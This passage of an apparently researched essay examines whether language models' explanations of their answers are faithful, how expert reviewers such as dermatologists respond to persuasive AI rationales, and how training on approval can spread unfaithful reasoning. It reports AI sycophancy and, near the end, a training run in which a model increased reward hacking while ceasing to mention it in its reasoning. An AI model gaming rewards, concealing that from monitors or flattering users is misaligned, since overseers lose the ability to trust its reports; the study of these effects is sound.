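None of these experiments compared how convincing an explanation was with how faithful it was. An older study, *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), made that comparison using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It looked at what an explanation implies about the model's other answers. For example, if a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too.

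Their measure, simulation precision, is

(related questions on which the reader's prediction matches the model's answer) / (related questions for which the explanation implies an answer).

The explanation about birds might lead a reader to expect the model to say "yes" for penguins, ostriches, sparrows and robins. If the model says "yes" only for sparrows and robins, the explanation's precision is 2/4 = 0.5, even though the model was right about eagles.

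A reader could see that this explanation is false, but another of their examples is harder to fault. When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich containing bacon, in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered yes and explained that most Moroccans are Muslim and pork is not commonly eaten there. A reader would then expect it to answer that pork belly is also hard to find there, but GPT-4 answered that it wasn't.

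On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, the explanations had a precision of 77% to 84%, where guessing would give about 50%. The researchers also had people rate how plausible each explanation was, based on whether it was factually correct and logically coherent. They then compared the four explanations for each question, two kinds from each of two models. The correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.012 by one method and 0.021 by another, so the explanations that people found most plausible were no better than the rest for predicting the model's other answers.

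Chen and colleagues argue that careless rating can't explain this, since different people's plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.38. But precision was itself a rough measure. They used language models to help write ten related questions for each explanation, and the explanation implied an answer to only about six of them. With so few questions, chance has a large effect on the score and could have hidden a weak relationship, though a strong one would probably still have shown up.

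A wrong prediction doesn't always mean that the explanation was unfaithful, either. If a model generates the claim that omnivores can use chopsticks and then answers that pigs can't, it may not classify pigs as omnivores. Chen and colleagues told their readers to rely on ordinary human knowledge in such cases, so they counted some consistent models as inconsistent.

### Do explanations improve predictions?

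Precision also leaves out how well a reader could have predicted the answers without an explanation. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how much explanations improved predictions. They gave 18 language models short descriptions of people or situations and asked for a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to resign. Other language models saw one such judgement and predicted the first model's answer for a similar case that differed in at most two features. They made this prediction once without the first model's explanation and once with it.

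If A₀ is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it, the normalized simulatability gain is

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. A gain of 1 means that the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means that they didn't help, and a negative figure means that they misled.

For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.50% to 82.05% with the explanations, a gain of 34.7% (9.55 / 27.50). Out of 1,000 predictions, about 275 would be wrong without the explanations and 180 with them. The 18 models had gains between 11.0% and 36.5%, over 7,000 pairs of cases. This is good evidence that a typical explanation contains some information about how a model will behave.

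The gain varied widely by subject, averaging 42.8% for diagnosing diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. In those dilemmas, several models' explanations made predictions worse. In one, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations were misleading enough that all five predictors got the related case wrong.

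Mayne and colleagues also tested whether the gain came from a model's knowledge of itself. They replaced each explanation with one from another family's model, which had given the same answer but had no access to the first model's workings. Across the five families, the replacements produced between 88% and 95% of the original gain. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 30.2% to 28.0% for Claude 4.5.

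They emphasise the remaining difference of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks. For expert review, the larger share, which an outsider can match, matters more. If an outsider can write an almost equally useful explanation, most of the information is in reasons that any competent model would give. A rationale that looks right to a dermatologist may often be roughly right about the model, because the model usually responds to the same signs as everyone else. It would be wrong when the model responds to something no one expects, such as the ink.

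Some of the gain may also have little to do with the reasons given. The predictors often expected a model to change its answer on the related case when it kept it. Explanations roughly halved this error in the weaker predictors and reduced it by about a third in the stronger ones. They could have done some of this merely by making the original answer sound settled. An explanation can also predict answers well while leaving out their cause, as Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail explanations did when they omitted race.

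The predictors in this study were all AI models, but Hong and Roth (2026) included people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a general-knowledge question and predicted its answer to an altered version, without an explanation in one phase and with one in the next. Explanations improved their predictions too, though practice could explain some of the improvement.

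Hong and Roth also used two AI judges of different strength. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15, because the stronger judge could already predict more answers unaided. The improvement also depended on how the researchers altered the questions. When they added background facts, the stronger judge got 63% right before it saw any explanation, which left less room for improvement. An expert who already knows how a model tends to answer might also learn less from its explanations than a novice would.

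### Training models to explain themselves

If explanations carry some information about behaviour, training might make them more informative. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (*Would This Change Your Answer?*, 2026) tried this with behaviour from ordinary conversations instead of exam questions. An AI agent looked for surprising responses, edited the prompts and checked which edits made the responses go away.

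In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B was explaining code that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. After the agent renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. The original names had apparently caused the mistake, but a programmer reading a fluent explanation of the code would have had no reason to suspect them.

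The researchers trained two models on thousands of such experiments. Models trained to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their behaviour got better at it, including on kinds of prompt they had not seen in training. When trained to write full explanations, the larger model got better at recognising when a hint had determined its answer, but the smaller one didn't.

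The trained explanations also had opposite effects on different AI models that read them. They helped weak predictors but misled strong ones by making confident, specific claims about what would change the answer, many of which were wrong. No one tested whether human experts would react like the strong predictors or the weak ones. A reviewer who couldn't check such confident, specific claims could well rate them highly.

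Karvonen and colleagues found no sign that models have special knowledge of themselves. A model trained on another model's behaviour predicted that behaviour as well as the other model did after the same training. This doesn't directly contradict Mayne and colleagues, who had found a small advantage from self-knowledge. Mayne's team compared freely written explanations from many models without such training, while Karvonen's team compared yes-or-no predictions from two small models after training.

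### Why one explanation can get different scores

Even researchers looking at the same text can disagree about whether it is faithful. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) collected 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer, and checked in three ways whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. A program searching for set phrases classed 74.4% of the texts as faithful. When a panel of language models reviewed the texts the program had rejected, the figure rose to 82.6%. A separate language model, asked whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, classed 69.7% as faithful.

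Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between mentioning a hint and relying on it. Suppose a model writes, "The professor suggested B, but I should check," works through some chemistry and chooses B. The phrase search would count this as faithful because it mentions the professor. A stricter judge might not, because the text presents the chemistry as the reason for the answer. For hints that encouraged a model to agree with someone, the panel method classed 97.3% of the texts as faithful and the stricter judge 53.9%. The choice of method also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B came first of twelve under the panel method and seventh under the stricter judge.

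All three figures are far above the 0% that Afolabi and colleagues recorded for ChatGPT and Gemini. The studies used different models and hints, and Young examined full chains of thought, while Afolabi and colleagues had asked for a few sentences. If length explains the gap, a doctor who sees only a short rationale could miss an influence that the longer text would have revealed.

The two kinds of test can give even more sharply different results. The table shows the results for two hypothetical explanations of a diagnosis for the boy with silver hair.

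| What decided the answer, and what the explanation cites | Redacting one cited sign | Looking for mention of a hint | Predicting answers to altered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three signs was enough; the explanation says so | Scores 0, because the other two signs are enough | No hint to mention | Scores well, because readers expect the answer to stay the same |
| A wrong hint was enough; the explanation cites the infections | Scores 0, because the hint is still there | Counts as unfaithful | Scores badly if the altered questions drop the hint, but may score well if they keep it |

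Causal density gives both explanations the same score, although only one reports the real cause. A prediction test can distinguish them only if some of the altered questions omit the hint. Similarly, using only photographs with no ink beside the mole would make the pigment-network rationale look more faithful than it is. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) concludes that no single measure of an explanation's quality is sufficient for every task.

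This weakens the strongest claims on both sides. Sceptics can't infer from a causal density of 10% that 90% of a model's stated reasons are invented. The hint experiments support their view better, because the researchers knew what had changed the answer, but they only show what can happen under a strong, artificial influence. Defenders can claim that explanations usually help an observer predict a model's behaviour in cases that resemble the original, but not that they identify the cause or will help in the unusual cases where a hospital most needs a warning.

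Chen and colleagues and Mayne and colleagues can also both be right. Suppose every explanation raises the accuracy of an observer's predictions from 72% to 82%, however convincing it is. Explanations would then be informative, as Mayne and colleagues found, but the more convincing ones would be no more informative than the rest, as Chen and colleagues found. A dermatologist who found one of two rationales for the same diagnosis more convincing would have no reason to think it was the more faithful one. Only Chen and colleagues directly compared how convincing explanations were with how informative they were, using general-knowledge questions and models from 2023. None of these studies made the comparison with experts judging explanations in their own field.

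## Does expertise protect a reviewer from a persuasive wrong explanation?

A dermatologist has two defences that a patient lacks against a wrong explanation. She knows, for example, how irregular the border of a harmless mole can be, so she may see that an irregular border is a weak reason for a model to suspect melanoma. If she has already made her own diagnosis, confirmation bias would also make her slow to give it up.

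A reviewer's knowledge and her attachment to her own diagnosis would both lead her to resist a wrong explanation. When the model is right, knowledge should help her recognise a good reason to change her mind, but attachment would make her reject it. An experiment on whether expertise protects reviewers therefore has to measure how they respond to both correct and incorrect advice.

In the experiments below, doctors made diagnoses but were not asked to approve or reject explanations. The results can show whether wrong advice changes an expert's conclusion, which is related to approval but not the same.

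### Four kinds of help with a skin diagnosis

The most detailed evidence comes from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of a study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. The study's figures in this section come from the preprint.

The researchers recruited 623 people without medical training and 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years in practice. The lay people looked at photographs of 12 moles and decided whether each was a melanoma. The physicians had the harder task of typing in their three most likely diagnoses, in order, for each of 12 photographs of skin conditions. Most of the photographs showed eczema, Lyme disease, a rash called pityriasis rosea or a lymphoma of the skin.

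A classifier also diagnosed every photograph. The researchers chose the images so that it was right on 10 of each lay person's 12 and on about 9.5 of each physician's. They randomly assigned each participant one of four kinds of help:

- the classifier's diagnosis and its confidence, with no explanation
- the same, with a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the classifier
- the same, with three similar photographs that had the same diagnosis
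- the same, with a short written explanation from a language model, GPT-4V

The researchers gave GPT-4V the photograph and the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, and prompted it to list reasons for that diagnosis. GPT-4V had no information about how the classifier had reached its diagnosis, so its explanations could be faithful to the classifier's process only by chance.

GPT-4V's explanations could still be convincing when the classifier was wrong. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole didn't match the other. Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, but harmless moles of this type can look asymmetrical too. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4V rarely invented signs but often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see.

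Three dermatologists graded all the explanations for correctness and for how much they would help with a diagnosis. Their agreement was 0.42 on correctness and 0.37 on helpfulness, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Specialists who read the same few lines about the same photograph often disagreed about whether the explanation was good.

### How the help changed accuracy

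The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, among participants who diagnosed each image before seeing the AI's answer. Physicians' accuracy is based only on the diagnosis they listed first.

| Kind of help | Lay people, all images | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Physicians, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 | +25.8 |
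| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 | +21.6 |
| Similar photographs | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 | +21.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 | +17.7 |

Written explanations made lay people follow the classifier more, whether or not it was right. The gap between the classifier's effect when right and when wrong was 34.5 points with a written explanation and 23.2 points without any explanation. The difference is 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 1 to about 22), so written explanations probably widen the gap, but it is uncertain by how much.

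The quality of the explanations mattered less than it should have. When the classifier was right, written explanations that the dermatologists graded as poor raised lay people's accuracy by 9 to 11 points more than poor heatmaps or poor sets of similar photographs did.

Lay people were right 69.7% of the time alone and 75.8% with the AI's help, but they would have reached 83.3% by copying the classifier every time, so they did not necessarily rely on it too much overall. Based on the figures in the table, adding a written explanation to the diagnosis improves accuracy as long as the classifier is right more than about 58% of the time, assuming that people would follow a worse classifier just as readily. The harm falls on the patients whom the classifier misdiagnoses.

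### Were the physicians resilient or harmed?

Press accounts of the study give different impressions of the physicians. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, reports that their accuracy held steady when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, emphasises that clinicians did best with no explanation. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) opens by warning that explanations might do more harm than good in some situations.

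Physicians in the preprint became 17.7 points more accurate when they received written explanations, so it does not show that the explanations harmed their accuracy. This gain was 8.1 points smaller than the gain from the diagnosis alone, but the interval for that difference runs from 20.7 points smaller to 4.4 points larger. The explanations may therefore have made the AI less useful or made no difference. DHInsights also notes that the difference was not significant. When the classifier was wrong, physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any kind of help.

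But the evidence that the physicians were resilient is also weak, because they had so little accuracy to lose. Without help, they listed the correct diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has been misled, but her accuracy stays the same.

By a rough calculation, the test had little power to detect harm. If the groups were similar in size, about 20 physicians would have made their own diagnoses before seeing written explanations, and together they would have seen about 50 wrong answers from the classifier. If their unaided accuracy on those images was typical, they would have diagnosed only about six of them correctly beforehand. So the finding that written explanations did them no harm depends on whether they kept about six correct diagnoses.

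Lay people who read a written explanation of a wrong answer lost 21.1 points of accuracy, or roughly 30% of their unaided accuracy. If physicians had been just as easily misled, they would have lost about 3.5 points, or 30% of their 11.5% accuracy. The study could not have ruled out a loss of that size, because when the classifier was wrong, the interval for the effect of adding a written explanation to the bare diagnosis ran from 9.3 points worse to 14.9 points better.

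The answer form may have protected the physicians too. A lay person who accepted the classifier's "melanoma" had to abandon "harmless", but a physician had three spaces and could list her own diagnosis first and the AI's second. Many seem to have done something like this. With the AI's help, the correct diagnosis appeared somewhere in the three spaces 43.5 percentage points more often, about twice the increase for the first space alone. A wrong suggestion in second place isn't penalized on this form, so physicians would look resilient even if they found the AI's reasons persuasive. Xu and colleagues don't test this possibility.

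### Resistance to correct advice

Xu told Zewe that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their own training, so they catch bad explanations. This is close to the view that experts judge a model's reasoning by its resemblance to their own. The check works when the diagnosis they have in mind is right. In this study, the diagnosis physicians had in mind was usually wrong, so the check would often have led them to reject a correct answer.

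The classifier was right about 80% of the time on the four main conditions, so physicians would have scored about 80% by copying its answer into the first space. With its help, they scored about 33%. They may not have known how accurate it was, and some counted its answer as a second or third possibility. Even so, the results suggest that correct advice failed to displace a wrong first choice in a large share of cases.

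Knowledge of dermatology would have helped the physicians tell the classifier's good answers from its bad ones. Instead, they seem to have been generally cautious, which protected them from a few errors but made them miss many correct diagnoses. This is an inference from averages, but the researchers recorded each physician's confidence before showing the AI's answer, so their data could be used to check whether the physicians who resisted correct advice were the ones who had been confident beforehand.

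The same study compared physicians with 320 medical students on the same images, which removes the difference in difficulty between the lay and medical tasks. Xu and colleagues classed participants as "deferential" if they were right only when the classifier was right. After adjustment for other characteristics, the proportion of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, with an interval from 0.4 to 13 points.

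This measure does not separate deference from ignorance. If a physician who ignores the AI entirely and is right 11.5% of the time sees two images that the classifier gets wrong, she has a 0.885² ≈ 78% chance of getting both wrong too, and would then count as deferential. For a lay person with an unaided accuracy of 69.7%, the chance is only 0.303² ≈ 9%. Students who knew less dermatology than the physicians would have scored as more deferential even if they trusted the AI no more. This also partly explains why participants classed as deferential had been less accurate before they received any help.

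### Seeing the AI's answer first

About half of the participants saw the AI's answer before making a diagnosis, then reconsidered with the answer hidden. A reviewer who hasn't yet formed a view has no belief to defend, so confirmation bias can't protect her from an error. The AI's answer may also shape what she notices in the photograph.

Columbia DBMI reports that clinicians became noticeably more deferential when they saw the AI's suggestion first, particularly with written explanations. Among physicians given written explanations, the deferential share was 19 points higher when they saw the suggestion first. After adjustment for age, experience and other factors, the difference shrank to 12.1 points, with an interval from −4.4 to 28.6 points. The differences for the other kinds of help were no clearer. The physicians' final accuracy was about the same in either order.

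According to the preprint's abstract, showing the AI's output first led to worse outcomes for both groups when the AI was wrong. The adjusted results are compatible with that claim but don't establish it, and they rely on the same faulty measure of deference. The idea remains plausible for physicians because of results from experiments in which doctors' initial accuracy was higher.

### Planted errors and trained physicians

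*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes one such experiment, a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual reference sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in each group chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician. Three physicians who didn't know which group a participant belonged to then graded the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

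| Measure | Advice without errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the group given erroneous advice on the other three scored about 28 points lower on reasoning in those cases. That is a large effect for physicians who had recently learned to check a model's output. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of one possible remedy.

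The comparison group had correct advice, though, and no group worked without AI. The 28-point difference could therefore combine two effects, since flawed advice may mislead physicians and also leaves them without the help of correct advice. On the cases with errors, the physicians would have scored around 57% (84.9 minus 28). If they would have scored 57% without AI, the flawed advice only failed to help them, but if they would have scored 75%, it lowered their score by 18 points.

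There is some reason to think the errors did mislead them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomised study, also with written cases, in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. If good advice adds little, losing it can't explain a fall of 28 points. But the same paper suggests the benefit may be greater for physicians with AI training, which Qazi and colleagues' participants had.

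The trial also can't show that the explanations caused the doctors' errors, because no group saw the same wrong diagnoses without supporting text. Doctors can follow a wrong answer even when it comes with no reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They saw ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

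| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience did help here. When the suggestion was wrong rather than right, the most experienced radiologists lost about 37 points and the least experienced about 60. But even the most experienced got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. These drops, too, partly reflect losing the help of a right suggestion. Since the three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right, this experiment is a better test of whether experience protects doctors than the comparison between physicians and lay people, who had different tasks.

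### Do explanations raise trust more than accuracy?

Explanations would weaken the protection that expertise gives if they made doctors more trusting without making them more accurate. The research doesn't clearly establish that explanations increase trust or that they fail to improve accuracy. On trust, Xu and colleagues cite a systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues (2024), whose title states that explanations "can increase or decrease" clinicians' trust.

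Some individual studies find that trust or confidence rises more clearly than accuracy. In the study of moles by Chanda and colleagues, showing the model's reasons raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses and their trust in the model, but did not significantly change their accuracy. Among the physicians in Xu and colleagues' study, those given written explanations gained the least accuracy, yet their confidence rose by 3.5 points. Confidence rose by 1.8 points among those given only the diagnosis, which could be chance. The two increases don't differ significantly, so this pattern is only suggestive.

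When the same physicians had written explanations, the more confident ones also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 before they had any help. For lay people, written explanations of wrong answers weakened the link between confidence and accuracy. So an explanation may help a doctor judge how far to trust her conclusion even when it doesn't improve the conclusion. However, the groups were small, and other kinds of experts may respond differently.

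Explanations can also improve accuracy a little. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had an average accuracy of 79.9% with a model's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. Accuracy here is the average of the share of melanomas they caught and the share of harmless moles they cleared. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. A good number of experts can therefore do worse with explanations even when the average rises, though researchers would need repeated tests to tell whether the same people are affected each time.

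### When experts resist and when they give way

These results seem to conflict with findings on psychologists and police officers, who trusted advice less when it contradicted what they expected. But an expert can trust contrary advice less and still follow it. Whether she follows it probably depends on how sure she was to begin with.

Suppose a mole is either a melanoma or harmless, the dermatologist is 75% sure that it is harmless, and a model that is right 80% of the time reports melanoma. If their errors are independent, the probability that the model is right is

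(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 0.20 / 0.35 ≈ 57%.

She should give way, although this will sometimes be a mistake. If she had been 90% sure, the probability would be 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%, and she should keep her own diagnosis. The rule for choosing between two answers is to follow the more reliable one.

An expert who follows this rule will accept some of the model's errors without being biased. She shows automation bias only if she defers when she had good reason to trust her own judgment more, or when a quick check would have exposed the error. If experts become less accurate when researchers plant errors, that doesn't by itself show whether they were biased or sensibly relying on a source that had seemed dependable. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study, for instance, had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

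Whether experts resist or give way may therefore depend partly on whether they had already reached a view. The mental health professionals in Bashkirova and Krpan's experiment had made a diagnosis before they saw the advice, while Qazi and colleagues' physicians could consult ChatGPT before settling on one. The pathologists, who moved about halfway towards the model's figure, fall between these cases because they had made their own estimates at least two weeks earlier. This is an inference from different tasks, and no experiment has yet varied both the strength of an expert's opinion and the quality of the contrary explanation.

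The kind of error should matter too. A dermatologist can see when a rationale cites a blue-white veil that isn't in the photograph. Training helps less when the sign is real but misleading, as with the asymmetry of the unusual mole. In the audit by DeGrave and colleagues, the dermatologists would have made the same mistake as the classifier for the same reason, so an expert would find an explanation of that error familiar and sound.

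Knowing dermatology helps little when the explanation leaves out the cause of the error, as with the inked mole. To suspect the ink, the dermatologist would need to know that ink misleads this kind of classifier. She could learn that from a record of the classifier's past mistakes, but not from a medical education or general advice to be critical of AI.

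## What happens when expert approval is used to train or clear a model

When a dermatologist approves a rationale that leaves out the ink, her mistake affects one patient. But if a developer trains the model on her approvals, the model will write more rationales like that one, and other dermatologists will read them. If a hospital treats her signature as a safety check, it may assume she checked more than she did.

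### How a bias in grading grows

In the simplest form of training on approval, a model writes a batch of rationales, experts approve some of them, and the developer trains the model to imitate the approved ones. The process then repeats with a new batch.

Suppose half of the first batch is faithful and the other half is unfaithful but familiar to the experts, who approve 60% of the faithful rationales and 80% of the unfaithful ones. Out of 100 rationales, they approve 30 faithful ones and 40 unfaithful ones. If the next batch has the same mix as the approved rationales, the faithful share falls from 50% to

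30 / (30 + 40) = 43%.

Each round multiplies the ratio of faithful to unfaithful rationales by 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The ratio starts at 1, so after five rounds it is 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24, and the faithful share is 0.24 / 1.24 ≈ 19%.

Selection can also increase the share of faithful rationales. If experts approve 80% of the faithful rationales and 60% of the unfaithful ones, the ratio of faithful to unfaithful grows by a third each round, and the faithful share reaches 81% after five rounds. The table compares these two cases with one where the bias is much weaker. All the approval rates are invented.

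| Rounds of selection | Approve 60% of faithful, 80% of unfaithful | Approve 60% of faithful, 62% of unfaithful | Approve 80% of faithful, 60% of unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% faithful | 50% faithful | 50% faithful |
| 1 | 43% | 49% | 57% |
| 5 | 19% | 46% | 81% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 34% | 99.7% |

The weak bias may be more realistic, since the only study of shared reasons, in which clinicians judged moles, found a very small effect. With the weak bias, the share of faithful rationales would take about 44 rounds to fall to 19%. If familiar rationales were faithful as often as unfamiliar ones, the share would not fall at all, however much the experts preferred familiar ones.

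The developer could not tell from its records which case applied. With either strong preference, experts approve 70% of the first batch and 76% of the batch written after five rounds, even though the share of faithful explanations falls to 19% in one case and rises to 81% in the other.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a general version of this calculation and show that it matches the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For a fixed property of a model's outputs, the change in its average level T over one training step is

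ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

where s is how much of the property an output has and ω is the factor by which training changes that output's probability. In the first example, s is 1 for a faithful rationale and 0 for an unfaithful one. Experts approve 70% of the batch overall, so ω is 0.6 / 0.7 ≈ 0.857 for faithful rationales. The average of ω is 1, so the covariance is 0.5 × 0.857 − 0.5 ≈ −0.07, which is the fall from 50% to 43%.

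The equation shows that a property can spread without anyone rewarding it if it tends to accompany something that people do reward. Soubki and colleagues compare this to a Soviet breeding experiment that selected foxes only for tameness but also produced floppy ears. Their simulations show that selection can't spread a property that no output has. If none of a model's rationales mentions the ink, experts can't make that admission more common through their approval, even if they would welcome it.

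The equation describes the change from one version of a model to the next. It doesn't forecast a whole training run, because approval rates may change, for instance if experts tire of seeing the same three signs in every rationale.

### From preferences to a trained model

Developers of chat models often use a longer process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. The developer trains a preference model to predict these choices, then adjusts the chat model so that its replies score highly. Because the preference model scores many replies that no person reads, a bias in the original choices can affect all of those replies.

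*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of what such choices reward. It defines sycophancy as seeking human approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user's mistake. The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, including truthfulness and agreement with the user's views, and estimated how well each feature predicted which reply people had preferred.

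Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which reply won. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also helped. But even a modest effect can grow over repeated rounds of selection. If agreeing replies won 56% of their comparisons with non-agreeing replies, and a developer kept the winner of each random pair, the share of agreeing replies would rise from 50% to 53% after one round and to 65% after five.

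Sharma and colleagues also tested whether people prefer a correction to a persuasive error. They collected 266 common misconceptions and showed crowd-workers, who had no internet access, one reply that agreed with the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. The crowd-workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. For the hardest misconceptions, the preference model behind Claude 2 rated the wrong reply higher 45% of the time. Because the crowd-workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, the experiment measures how appealing a well-written error is rather than whether people prefer their own views.

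When the researchers used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, two kinds of sycophancy became less common. But during reinforcement learning against the preference model, the AI became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human preferences were not its only source.

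Later work supports a role for the training that follows a model's initial stage of learning from a large body of text. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families. Models that had completed only the initial stage mostly did not drop a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did. The further training includes imitation of example replies as well as preference training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of preferences. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that research on sycophancy measures what models write without studying how people perceive it.

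None of these studies had experts grade reasons. Experts should recognise more misconceptions in their own field than crowd-workers do, but they can still reward other qualities. The law professors described earlier, for example, tended to choose longer answers, so a model trained on their votes would probably write longer ones. It is hard to find experiments that train a model on experts' approval of its rationales and then measure whether those rationales are faithful.

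### Can preference training work against faithfulness?

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) argues that training on human ratings of explanations amounts to training for plausibility. Language models learn from human writing, so their explanations sound human from the start, and raters then reward the ones that seem coherent to them. The paper concludes that the aims of such training "could potentially be at odds with" faithful explanation, but it does not test this argument.

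Preference training lowers the share of faithful explanations only if convincing explanations are faithful less often than the rest. If raters can't tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, their approval may be unrelated to faithfulness, and selecting for approval would then leave that share unchanged. Chen and colleagues found that plausible explanations were no more informative than others, which fits this possibility.

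Training on expert approval is likely to favour false explanations when the model's real reason is a bad one. Agarwal and colleagues imagine a model that predicts epilepsy from the day of the week of the patient's appointment but cites the patient's white blood cell count and serotonin level. A physician would reject the true explanation and might accept the false one. If she did, training on her verdicts would favour false explanations for the models whose faults she most needs to see. When a model relies on ordinary medical signs, the faithful explanation is also the convincing one, so the same training could do no harm or even help.

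### An accidental penalty on written reasoning

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe an accident at Google that put this kind of pressure on a model. During one training run, a penalty for reward hacking was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

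Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any released model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

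The 61% refers to vocabulary, so it doesn't mean that the model mentioned 61% fewer hacks. If there were 100 hacks at the start, the model would have mentioned 89 and left out 11. After a 26% increase, there would be 126 hacks, with 80 mentioned and 46 not. On this rough estimate, unmentioned hacks quadrupled while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth, though the two measures it combines may not count exactly the same things.

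In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the earlier run. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The penalty was not expert approval, but it resembles a dermatologist rejecting a rationale because it cites the ink. Her rejection lowers the reward for rationales that disclose the ink's influence. If she approves the same diagnosis when the rationale cites the pigment network, the model can continue to rely on the ink without losing reward. The incentive would be different if she reported the fault and the developer penalised the model for changing its diagnosis when ink was present.

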